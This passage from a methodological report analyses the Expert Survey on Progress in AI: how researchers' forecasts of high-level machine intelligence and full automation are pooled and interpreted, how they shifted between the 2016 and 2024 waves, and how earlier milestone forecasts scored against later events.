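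The method fails on the survey data because many people answer 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined result 0%. Adamczewski could apply it only after replacing extreme answers with milder ones. When he raised answers below 10% to 10% and lowered answers above 90% to 90%, he got roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. He thinks this discards too much information, since the survey asks people for the dates at which they would give 10% and 90%.

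In a repeated survey, the mean is more stable than the median when opinion is polarized. Adamczewski found that answers about FAOL in 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and 100%. If 52 of 100 people say 5% and 48 say 95%, the median is 5%. If four people then move from the low group to the high one before the next wave, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only from 48% to 52%. The median is less sensitive to a few careless or extreme answers, but when opinion is split, a small shift can change it by a lot. The HLMI answers were not split in this way, so this is less of a risk for them.

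Adamczewski treats the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two wordings of the same question and combines the answers. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. Combining the questions this way accounts for nearly all of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, because his other settings barely changed the 50% dates when he kept the questions separate.

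His reason is that readers will remember one date, and if they have two, they can choose the one that suits them. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 results, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and 13 gave neither. He also points out that the original team already averages over the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which also produce different forecasts.

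Pooling stops people from dropping the later date without saying so, but 2073 is a compromise that depends on the weights. If every answer had counted equally, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight and the date would presumably have been earlier. A reader who thinks one of the questions was badly worded has no reason to give it half the weight. The pooled date also hides how heavily researchers' answers depend on the wording, which the two separate dates show. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in this change.

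The forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* shared his report and included an offer to bet against people who expect advanced AI much sooner. The reanalysis found no new skepticism among researchers. Its later date comes from FAOL answers that AI Impacts had already published. The post's title is still a fair criticism of people who quote only the HLMI date.

### What an interval around the forecast means

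The charts of the 2023 results show a narrow band around the aggregate curve, labeled as a 95% confidence interval. The researchers calculate it by bootstrapping. A computer draws 1,714 people at random from the 1,714 respondents, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and computes the average curve. It does this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

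The band shows how much the average might differ if other people from the same population had happened to respond. If individual probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, as the answers for 20 years ahead roughly suggest, the average of 1,714 people has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. For the 461 people who answered in 2022, it would be 3.2 points. Grace and colleagues warn that the band narrowed in 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers agreed more.

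The raw answers about HLMI show that they hadn't. In each row of this table, 15% of the answers lie below the first figure and 15% lie above the last.

| 2023 question about HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
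| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Opinions on FAOL ranged even more widely. For a 50% chance, the same three figures were 20, 70 and 200 years.

Adamczewski therefore replaces the confidence band with a shaded area that contains the middle half of the individual curves. He tried showing the middle 95%, but it covered almost the whole chart. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Disagreement between people explains only part of that spread, because some respondents answered a differently worded question. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

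Grace and colleagues use another kind of interval in their chart of the milestones. The bar beside each milestone runs from the year the average curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%, and shows how uncertain the respondents collectively are about the date. With ten times as many respondents, the bar would stay about the same length, while a confidence band would shrink to about a third of its width.

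None of these intervals gives the chance that the forecast is wrong. If all 1,714 respondents shared the same mistaken assumption about computer hardware, the confidence band would be just as narrow. The band also leaves out errors from non-response and question wording. The two answer formats alone produced forecasts 17 years apart, several times what sampling error could explain.

Adamczewski recommends reporting two points, for example a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, rather than only the year with a 50% chance, so that readers can see that the forecast covers a range of years. This is good advice whether one combines answers by mean or median, although that choice affects the outer dates more than the 50% date.

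### What to publish with the forecast

Anyone who publishes an aggregate forecast should release the individual answers, with names removed, because nobody can recover them from the average. The file should show which version of each question a person received, include and mark the answers the team discarded, and leave any answer of "never" as it was given. Grace and colleagues put their anonymized data and full questionnaire on the Open Science Framework, a public archive.

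The code matters as well. According to Adamczewski, earlier analyses of the survey used notebooks, files that mix code and results, and someone had to run their parts by hand in an undocumented order. When he applied the original method with his own code, the 50% date for FAOL came out as 2110 rather than the published 2116. Six years is a small difference for a date so far away, but he doesn't explain it, and a reader can't find the cause without both sets of code.

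Adamczewski's code is public and comes with the source data and automatic tests. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which announced the report, invites anyone to use the code for their own analyses. The flexible curves, however, come from MakeDistribution, a paid service built on methods that Adamczewski developed and keeps proprietary. He has published the fitted curves for the 2023 data, so others can reproduce his results, but they would need the service to fit new answers in the same way. Since the choice of curve made so little difference, another team could use gamma curves and get nearly the same results.

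AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists all four waves but links to a reanalysis and open code only for 2023. The other waves need both if the series is to use one method throughout. Adamczewski writes that AI Impacts plans to use his code for future surveys, and the code makes it easy to change settings. If AI Impacts had published HLMI alone by the old method for one wave and his pooled median for the next, the headline date could have moved from 2047 to 2073 even if every respondent gave the same answers. A team that adopts a new method should therefore publish the new wave under both methods and recalculate the earlier waves under the new one. For each wave, it should give the dates for 20%, 50% and 80%, by mean and by median, and show HLMI and FAOL separately even if it also pools them.

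## Repeating the survey and interpreting the change

In the 2016 wave, the aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of existing by 2061. In the 2024 wave, that date was 2042. The table shows the 50% date for HLMI alongside the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) and the main results on risk and policy.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
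| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI, median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | – | 5% or 10%, depending on the version | 5% (broad), 10% (loss of control), 5% (100 years) | 10% (broad) |
| Most optimistic if AI progress is slower / as now / faster | – | – | 35% / 27% / 38% | 34% / 29% / 34% |
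| Want society to prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. A dash means that the wave didn't include the question or that Portfolio gives no figure for it. The original 2016 paper put FAOL 122 years away, in 2138, but Grace and colleagues use 2136 when they compare the waves.

### Dates and distances

Portfolio emphasizes that the distance to HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18. The distance would have shrunk by eight of those 27 years even if the forecast date had stayed at 2061, because the surveys were eight years apart. The next table shows the forecast date separately from the distance, which is counted from the year of each survey.

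| | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to HLMI | 45 to 37 years (−18%) | 37 to 24 years (−35%) | 24 to 18 years (−25%) |
| Change in the HLMI date | 2 years earlier | 12 years earlier | 5 years earlier |
| Distance to FAOL | 120 to 142 years (+18%) | 142 to 93 years (−35%) | 93 to 74 years (−20%) |
| Change in the FAOL date | 28 years later | 48 years earlier | 18 years earlier |

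Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted time until HLMI fell by eight years, but six years had passed, so the predicted date moved only two years earlier. Nearly all of the change in the predicted date came after 2022.

Grace and colleagues write that the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. They also put the 2022 forecast at 37 years, which gives 2059 and a change of only twelve years, so the extra year is probably due to rounding. The forecast time to HLMI also fell by thirteen years, from 37 to 24, but one of those years had passed between the surveys. AI Impacts announced that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by "1-5 decades", a range that runs from this change to the 48-year change for FAOL.

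### No clear trend before 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved slightly earlier, while the FAOL date moved almost three decades later. The forecasts for specific tasks and occupations don't show which change to believe. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also gave later dates than those in 2016 for automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, and an earlier date only for AI researchers.

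Some of the change in the task forecasts may come from how the question is asked. Respondents estimate how many years from now a task will become feasible, so they can't give a date in the past. If the 2016 forecast for a task was 2020, the 2022 forecast can't be earlier than 2022, even if everyone thinks machines can already do the task. The forecast then counts as having moved later.

The two-year change in the HLMI date between the 2016 and 2022 surveys is too small to be good evidence that researchers became more optimistic. With 461 answers in 2022, sampling error alone could move the forecast probability about three percentage points either way. That probability rises from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2059, or about 1.3 points a year, so three points correspond to at least two years. The method of averaging matters about as much. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the paper on the 2019 survey, combined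 the 2016 answers differently and got 2058 instead of 2061, a larger difference than the change between the two surveys.

### Why the dates fell after 2022

The evidence for the drop between 2022 and 2023 is much stronger. Separate groups of respondents answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, and the distance to the forecast date shrank by about 35% in both groups, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

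Grace and colleagues also tested the change using Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping the most extreme answers. They applied it to the answers of people who had named a year for a 50% chance. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference as large as the HLMI one would arise in about 1 in 10,000 comparisons, and a difference as large as the FAOL one in about 1 in 200.

The answer format alone does not explain the change either. The fixed-years format produces later dates, but even in that format the 2023 forecast was 34 years until HLMI. The combined 2022 forecast was 37 years, although it included the format that produces earlier dates.

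Changes in wording can't explain the drop. AI Impacts describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those of 2022 and 2016. The HLMI question also comes at the start of the questionnaire, before the topics the team added in 2023.

The move from two venues to six is a more plausible explanation for the shift. The team checked this by looking separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues, and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. If the new venues alone had caused the shift, the NeurIPS and ICML group would still have given HLMI only a 40% chance by 2047, and the other 42% of respondents would have had to give it 64% on average to bring the combined figure up to 50%.

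Newcomers to the field could have a similar effect even within the same venues, but fourteen months is a short time for that to happen. In all three waves up to 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI earlier than those with one from North America, and in 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if their share of the sample had grown by twenty percentage points since 2022, the overall date would have moved by only about two years. AI Impacts could check for this effect more directly by comparing the answers of people who were on the list of authors in both years.

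People who expect HLMI soon may also have become more willing to answer. The response rate was about the same in both waves, 17% and 15%, but that doesn't rule out a change in who responded. The most obvious group to consider is people with a special interest in the subject. In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. If all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, leaving them out would lower the combined probability for that year from 50% to 46%, which would move the 50% date by only a few years.

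So most of the 2023 shift probably comes from researchers changing their minds. This reasoning doesn't extend to the whole period since 2016. If the median respondent in 2024 had worked in the field for six years, as in 2016, about half of the respondents had entered it since 2018 and had no 2016 forecast to revise.

The five-year move between 2023 and 2024 is less reliable than the one before it. If the same proportion of respondents answered the HLMI question as in 2023, about 970 people did, and the sampling error in the comparison is almost three percentage points, or two to three years. The FAOL date also came closer, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But a change in the sample is harder to rule out than in 2023, because the response rate fell by a third and the team discarded almost a quarter of the replies, which came from people it had invited by mistake.

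### Was it ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third waves. Grace calls it the "most salient" explanation for the shift in *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the 2023 results. She was surprised by the size of its effect, because the HLMI date had hardly moved in the previous six years.

AI researchers should have been among the people least surprised by ChatGPT, since GPT-3, an earlier language model from the same company, was already two years old when they answered the 2022 survey. Grace suggests two possible explanations for their surprise. AI is a big field, and many researchers may not know what people in other parts of it are doing. Or they may adjust their forecasts to what everyone else seems to expect, in which case the public reaction to ChatGPT affected their forecasts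 more than the system itself did.

If researchers had been following the public mood, their views on the dangers should have shifted as well, since people discussed those at least as much in 2023. Grace points out that the answers about extinction barely moved. The share of researchers who thought that public concerns about future risks from AI came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research also changed little, from 59% in 2022 to 55% a year later. This makes it less likely that researchers were only following the public mood, though people might defer to others about the pace of technology but not about its dangers.

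There is also some evidence that respondents did not suddenly realize AI was speeding up. The share who thought progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their career rose only from 56% to 60%, and it had been 67% in 2016.

Of the 32 milestone tasks in both waves, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because fourteen months had passed between the waves, the average time remaining shrank by more than two years. Most of these tasks were expected within about ten years, and for a task ten years away, that is over a fifth of the remaining time. The small shift in dates is therefore weak evidence against the idea that researchers were impressed by what language models could do.

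The 2024 wave is a better reason not to attribute the whole change to ChatGPT. A single surprise should shift forecasts once, but the HLMI date moved another five years in the following fourteen months. Either researchers were slow to absorb the surprise or later developments added to it. Surveys more than a year apart can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4 or anything else in the same interval. AI Impacts could learn more by asking respondents whether their forecasts had changed over the past year and, if so, why.

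The interviewer asked Grace whether to extrapolate the trend and expect another large drop in the next survey. She thought another fall was more likely than a rise but hadn't seen enough of a trend to predict one. She said she wouldn't be very surprised if the dates rose, though a ten-year rise would probably have surprised her more than the drop had. The drop in the next survey was smaller. Her caution also makes sense in principle, because a researcher who expects to give HLMI by 2047 a higher probability next year already has a reason to give it that probability now. If forecasts keep moving in a direction that anyone could have predicted, the forecasters are making a mistake, but three falling dates in eight years aren't enough to show that they are.

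### Views on risk, safety research and pace

From 2016 to 2023, researchers' forecasts of HLMI's consequences changed much less than their forecasts of when it would arrive. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, the median respondent gave HLMI a 20% chance of an extremely good long-run effect. That median had fallen to 10% by 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The median chance of an extremely bad effect was 5% in all three surveys.

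The median stayed constant, but between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad effect at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. On this question, researchers seem to have become less worried in the same year that public worry rose sharply.

Part of the fall may come from who reached the question. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents (76%) answered it, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 (97%) in 2023. If the people who gave up partway through in 2022 were mostly unconcerned about AI risk, their absence raised that year's figures. But this can't easily explain the whole drop, because the 2022 figure would fall from 48% to 38% only if 7% or fewer of the missing people would have given a 10% chance or more.

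In 2024, answers to the broad question about extinction or disempowerment moved in the opposite direction. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median exaggerates the change because 47% of respondents had already given 10% or more in 2023, so a small increase in that share was enough to raise the median to 10%.

Combining the three versions of the question gives a steadier comparison. In 2024, 1,489 people answered one of them. Their mean answer was 18.2%, with 51% giving at least a 10% chance and 26% giving at least 25%. SMARTmania puts the median for this group at 10%. The 2023 answers, combined in the same way, have a mean of about 16.6%, with 47% giving at least a 10% chance.

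The increase from 47% to 51% is larger than sampling error would normally produce with so many answers, but a modest change in who responds could produce it. If, relative to everyone else, people who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe had become 1.2 times as likely to answer as they were in 2023, the share would have risen by that much without anyone changing their mind.

The ratings of harmful scenarios are some evidence against the explanation that the 2024 sample included more worried people. If it had, the ratings should have risen, unless the extra people worried only about the most extreme outcomes. The share of respondents who thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% in 2023 to 83% in 2024, and the share for manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. Concern about dangerous groups getting engineered viruses and other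 powerful tools, about authoritarian control and about inequality stayed level or fell slightly, from 71–73% to 69–72%. Fewer than half of the 2024 respondents (46% and 43%) had this level of concern about two scenarios in which a powerful AI system has badly set goals or causes a catastrophe.

Since 2022, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment has been 5% or 10% under every wording and in every wave. Whether researchers have become more worried since then depends on the question and the two years compared.

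Support for AI safety research shows a clearer trend. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. The question had 167 answers in the first survey and 263 in the second, so the 19-point rise has a margin of error of about nine points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The later increases, to 70% and 72%, are too small to interpret, so the change in opinion came before ChatGPT.

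Answers changed in the same direction on a safety problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents in 2022 considered this problem more important and harder to solve than those in 2016 had. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

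There are only two measurements of opinion on the pace of progress, and they are nearly the same. The share of respondents who said slower progress would make them most optimistic went from 35% to 34%. Within that total, answers shifted toward the stronger option, with "much slower" rising from 5% to 9% of all respondents and "somewhat slower" falling from 30% to about 25%.

### The 2019 survey

Only one published comparison follows the same researchers over time. It comes from the 2019 survey led by Baobao Zhang, which included both a new sample and a panel of people from the 2016 wave.

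For the fresh sample, the team wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. Those who took part answered in September and October 2019. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. The team received 524 responses and excluded 214 that had no answers to the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities didn't rise over time and two that were unintelligible, which left 296. Respondents had weaker publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities.

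The new sample forecast when "human-level" machine intelligence would arrive, rather than "high-level" machine intelligence. Human-level meant that machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They didn't have to do the tasks more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

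*Forecasting AI Progress* presents this as a sign of stability, since the 2016 answers give 2058 when combined the same way. But the 2019 standard was easier to meet, so researchers with unchanged views should have given an earlier date. Either they had become more skeptical or they paid little attention to the details of the definition.

The team also wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 of them (24%) replied. The team could match 49 of these to their earlier answers. They got the original definition of HLMI and the same answer format as in 2016. Their aggregate forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 (46 years away in 2016) to 2076 (57 years away in 2019).

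This change is not statistically significant. If individual probabilities varied as much as they did in 2023, the average of 49 answers has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even a shift of 14 years could easily be due to chance. Still, the panel results make it unlikely that the 2016 respondents had become far more optimistic by 2019.

In other respects the 2019 survey resembles the ESPAI waves. People who named years gave distances 57% shorter than people who estimated probabilities, and researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave distances 49% shorter than those with one from North America. The median probability of an extremely bad effect was 2%, lower than in any ESPAI wave, though the "human-level" definition may have contributed. Forecasts for some milestones moved much earlier than the HLMI date would suggest. By the team's method, the forecast for an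 AI system writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. The team thinks recent advances in language processing may explain this.

### Asking the same people or a fresh sample

The 2019 results from the panel and the fresh sample could both be accurate. Researchers who had been in the field since 2016 may have grown more skeptical, while more optimistic newcomers kept the average where it was. We can't tell from the dates, 2076 for the panel and 2060 for the fresh sample, because the two groups got different definitions. The team could have tested this explanation by giving half of the fresh sample the original definition.

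Giving both groups the same question would also have helped to measure conditioning, the effect of earlier questions on later answers. Panel members had taken the survey before, and some may have kept thinking about HLMI, remembered their answers or read the widely discussed paper on the results. Any of these could change their answers in 2019 in ways that would not be expected of researchers who had never taken part. To estimate the effect, a team can compare panel members with new respondents of similar experience who answer the same question. Drawing a fresh sample each time largely avoids this problem, although by 2024 many authors had received two earlier invitations.

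The main practical weakness of a panel is that it loses members. In 2019 the team kept 49 of the original 352 people, or 14%. Another round with the same rate of loss would leave about seven people.

The people who remain may also differ from those who leave. Among the 2016 respondents who did not answer again, 29% had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. When the team considered several characteristics together, none was significantly linked to responding. Still, people with Asian degrees tend to expect HLMI sooner, and the 49 panel members had given a slightly later date in 2016 (2062) than the full group (2058). Such a difference doesn't distort the change within the panel as long as the people who left would have changed their minds in the same way, but a team can't check that without their answers.

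A fresh sample is clearly better for describing what AI researchers think in a given year, because the field is full of recent arrivals and a panel from 2016 would by now contain nobody with less than ten years' experience. A large enough panel is better for finding out whether individuals have changed their minds.

AI Impacts could add a panel of earlier respondents to its next fresh sample. If 14% of the 2,778 respondents from 2023 answered again and the team could match them to their earlier answers, the panel would have about 390 members, eight times as many as in 2019. Paying them $50 each, the 2023 rate, would cost less than $20,000.

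## Checking old forecasts against what happened

The first wave of ESPAI ran in the summer of 2016. The earliest date in its fixed-years questions was ten years ahead, so nobody could check those answers until the summer of 2026. Some of the years that other respondents named arrived much sooner.

### Deciding what counts as success

Anyone scoring these forecasts has to decide what counts as success before looking at the evidence, because the milestones are open to interpretation. A task counts as feasible if a top laboratory could do it within a year, even if none tries. A public demonstration therefore proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

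The forecast for Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, is hard to judge. The 2016 respondents were 90% sure that a machine would be able to beat the best players by 2023, and none had. But no leading laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt, so the task may have been feasible. *Atari early*, a short post about the first of these forecasts to come due, mentions that an Angry Birds competition's website cited the survey as pressure to do better, so forecasts can apparently also influence how hard people try.

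In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Patrick Levermore (2023) counted a task as achieved only if someone had publicly done it. He allowed a year for the work, so in February 2023, more than six and a half years after the survey, he checked what respondents had expected within five and a half years. His rule is easy to apply, but it makes progress look slower than it was because it misses anything that laboratories achieved in private or could have done but didn't attempt.

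Conditions in the wording cause further disputes. The StarCraft milestone requires a program to win at least half its games against the best players "given a video of the screen". DeepMind's AlphaStar beat nearly all human players in 2019, but it didn't reliably beat the very best, and it didn't work from the screen image. For the Python milestone, the system should get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models are trained on many sorting programs, and scorers disagree on whether that breaks the condition.

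It helps to have several people judge each milestone separately and to publish their reasons. Levermore judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

### The school essay

In 2016, forty-two people estimated when it would be feasible for a machine to write an essay that would earn high grades in a high-school history class and "pass plagiarism detectors". Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 9.6 years, which Grace and colleagues reported as 2026.

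The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, dates AI's success at the history essay to 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. That date is defensible but not certain. Levermore did not count the essay as achieved in February 2023, and a teacher who marked two of ChatGPT's history essays that winter gave each 9 out of 20 or less. Stronger models followed within weeks. If one of them wrote a good enough essay in early 2023, a leading laboratory could presumably have built such a model within a year of early 2022, so early 2022 is the earliest defensible date of feasibility. The 2016 respondents probably took "plagiarism detectors" to mean software that finds copied text, but someone who includes software that recognizes AI writing could argue for a later date.

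The forecast was therefore three or four years too late. This error is smaller than it sounds, because the forecast was a curve of probability over time. Grace and colleagues did not publish the full curve for the essay, but a gamma curve that reaches 50% at 9.6 years typically gives between 25% and 40% by early 2022 or early 2023. An event with that probability shouldn't surprise anyone who relied on the forecast. With only 42 answers, sampling error alone could also have moved the 50% date by two or three years.

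Alexander nevertheless calls the same forecast exactly right. He uses the median answer of people who named a year, which was 2023, while Grace and colleagues combined both answer formats. Neither choice is wrong, but a scorer who picks the format after seeing the result can make the forecast look three years more or less accurate. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the results more fully than the paper does, so a careful scorer would use it to check both calculations.

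### Twelve milestones

The next table shows both versions of the 2016 forecast and the 2022 median. The combined dates come from Grace and colleagues, and the medians from Alexander. The last column gives his 2023 verdict and any disagreements from others.

| Milestone | 2016, formats combined | 2016, median | 2022, median | State in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | Reached in 2019 |
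| Write simple Python algorithms | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | Reached in 2021; disputed |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | Reached in 2022 |
| Explain moves in computer games | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | Reached in 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | Reached in 2023; disputed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Open; *Atari early* treats it as reached |
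| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | Open; disputed |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Open |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Open |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | Open |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Open |

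Tasks involving language and code were achieved earlier than forecast, while laundry came later. Levermore found the same pattern across all 32 milestones, with faster progress than forecast in text generation and coding and slower progress in games and robotics. Most of the games can be played on an ordinary computer, so hardware can't explain all of the delays. Laboratories may have lost interest in games once language models became more valuable.

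The last column badly needs updating. By October 2026, the median dates forecast in 2022 for StarCraft and Angry Birds had passed, and several more were due the next year. AI mathematics in particular has changed a great deal since 2023. The 2022 respondents had already brought the forecast date for the Putnam forward by 24 years and the date for publishable theorems forward by 29, and later events suggest they were right.

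Forecasts about whole occupations take longer to check. In 2016 the combined forecast for truck driving was 2027, and for retail sales it was 2031. Neither date has arrived, so people still driving trucks isn't yet evidence against the forecast. The forecasts are also about whether the machines could be built, so the share of trucks that drive themselves would be a poor measure of their accuracy.

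The 2023 wave will provide many more forecasts to check. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected several by 2028, including building a payment processing website and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further to improve it).

### What the published scorings found

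Levermore used the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities:

B = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

The 2016 respondents originally scored 0.19. This became 0.21 after Levermore changed two of his verdicts, deciding that machines had not beaten the best StarCraft players and that they could explain their moves in games. He also calculated the scores respondents would have received if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Both scores are worse, so the respondents had the overall pace about right.

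The respondents were better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve by early 2023 than which ones. Levermore estimates that they expected about nine successes, and he counted ten. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. The respondents' forecasts for individual tasks were only slightly better than that.

The forecasts did contain some information about the order, since the score rose to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled them at random among the tasks. His method also treats respondents a little unfairly. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, although a curve through those points would be higher there. Fitting curves would probably improve the score somewhat, but not enough to make it impressive.

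Alexander's verdict on the 2016 survey is more enthusiastic. He counts six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and finds the accuracy "mind-boggling". However, his tables contradict each other on two milestones, transcribing speech and turning a video into a 3D model of the scene. The table for the 2016 forecasts lists both as reached earlier than forecast, but the table for the 2022 forecasts lists both as not yet reached. If neither had been reached, only four of the 2016 forecasts were too late.

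### Why the 2022 forecasts look so much worse

By Alexander's count, all nine milestones reached so far had arrived before the 2022 respondents' median date. Eight of them came before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance. The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

The score of nine to zero is partly due to when he checked. Almost all of the 2022 forecasts were for 2024 or later, so by 2023 those milestones could have been met early but couldn't yet be late. A fair test of a five-year forecast requires waiting at least five years, and longer to count all the milestones that are met late.

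Some of the nine weren't forecasts, because the survey still included milestones that machines had already reached. In 2022, three years after a program had met the poker milestone, respondents predicted it for 2027. They made the same mistake about grouping unfamiliar images and writing Python code, both of which Alexander dates to 2021. Perhaps they assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past, although a few answered zero.

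Alexander thinks the five milestones that ChatGPT reached a few months after the survey closed are a fairer test. Respondents had put these between four and ten years away, about as far off as other hard-sounding tasks. If the forecasts for all 32 tasks had been sound, about three tasks would still have arrived before their 10% date. ChatGPT alone reached five, which is more than expected but not overwhelmingly more. The clearer failing is that many respondents evidently didn't know what machines could already do outside their own specialty.

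He suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for the difficulty of the task, whatever year they are asked. Someone who says "about six years" for every moderately hard task will be about right in 2016 if AI can do the task by 2022 or 2023, but wrong if they give the same answer in 2022. If respondents had answered only in this way, every date would have moved six years later between the two waves, whereas firm beliefs about dates would have kept them the same. The median milestone moved three years later. This fits a mixture of the two, though respondents who had learned that some tasks were harder than expected would also have moved their dates.

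### When many forecasts fail together

ChatGPT's five milestones also show why the 32 milestones are not separate tests. The tasks depend on the same methods and hardware, so one advance in language models can make many forecasts wrong at once, and robotics forecasts can all be late for one shared reason.

In Levermore's scoring, the expected total was 9 and the actual total was 10. If the tasks were independent and the forecasts sound, the actual total would usually fall between about 5 and 13. If each pair of outcomes instead had a correlation of 0.2, a value used only for illustration, the usual range would be 0 to about 20. A total of 10 is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks, and a total of 3 or 17 wouldn't have been strong evidence against it.

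The best remedy for selective reporting is to score all the milestones together and repeat the exercise at several dates, with separate results for language, mathematics, games and robotics. There are enough hits and misses to support almost any story if only one kind is reported. *Atari early* similarly cautions against reading much into the results before resolving a few more tasks.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

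One milestone added in 2023 may produce the largest error in the series. A machine is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one "without more input from humans". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

In Grace and colleagues' chart of milestones, solving the unsolved mathematics problem comes just after HLMI, which was forecast for 2047. One person could not consistently hold that view, since HLMI includes every task that human workers do, and mathematicians work on these problems. But the averages come from overlapping but different groups, as they do for the gap between HLMI and full automation. The respondents also expected a machine to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve such a problem.

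In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the seven problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Next Web reports that OpenAI acknowledges possible errors in the results without Lean proofs (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

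Before a scorer counts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim as reaching the milestone, mathematicians would have to accept a full solution, and OpenAI would have to show that the model worked without human help after receiving the problem. The milestone also allows less famous problems from other lists, so it could be met even if the Navier–Stokes claim fails. If any of these results qualifies, the forecast date was more than twenty years too late.

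### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

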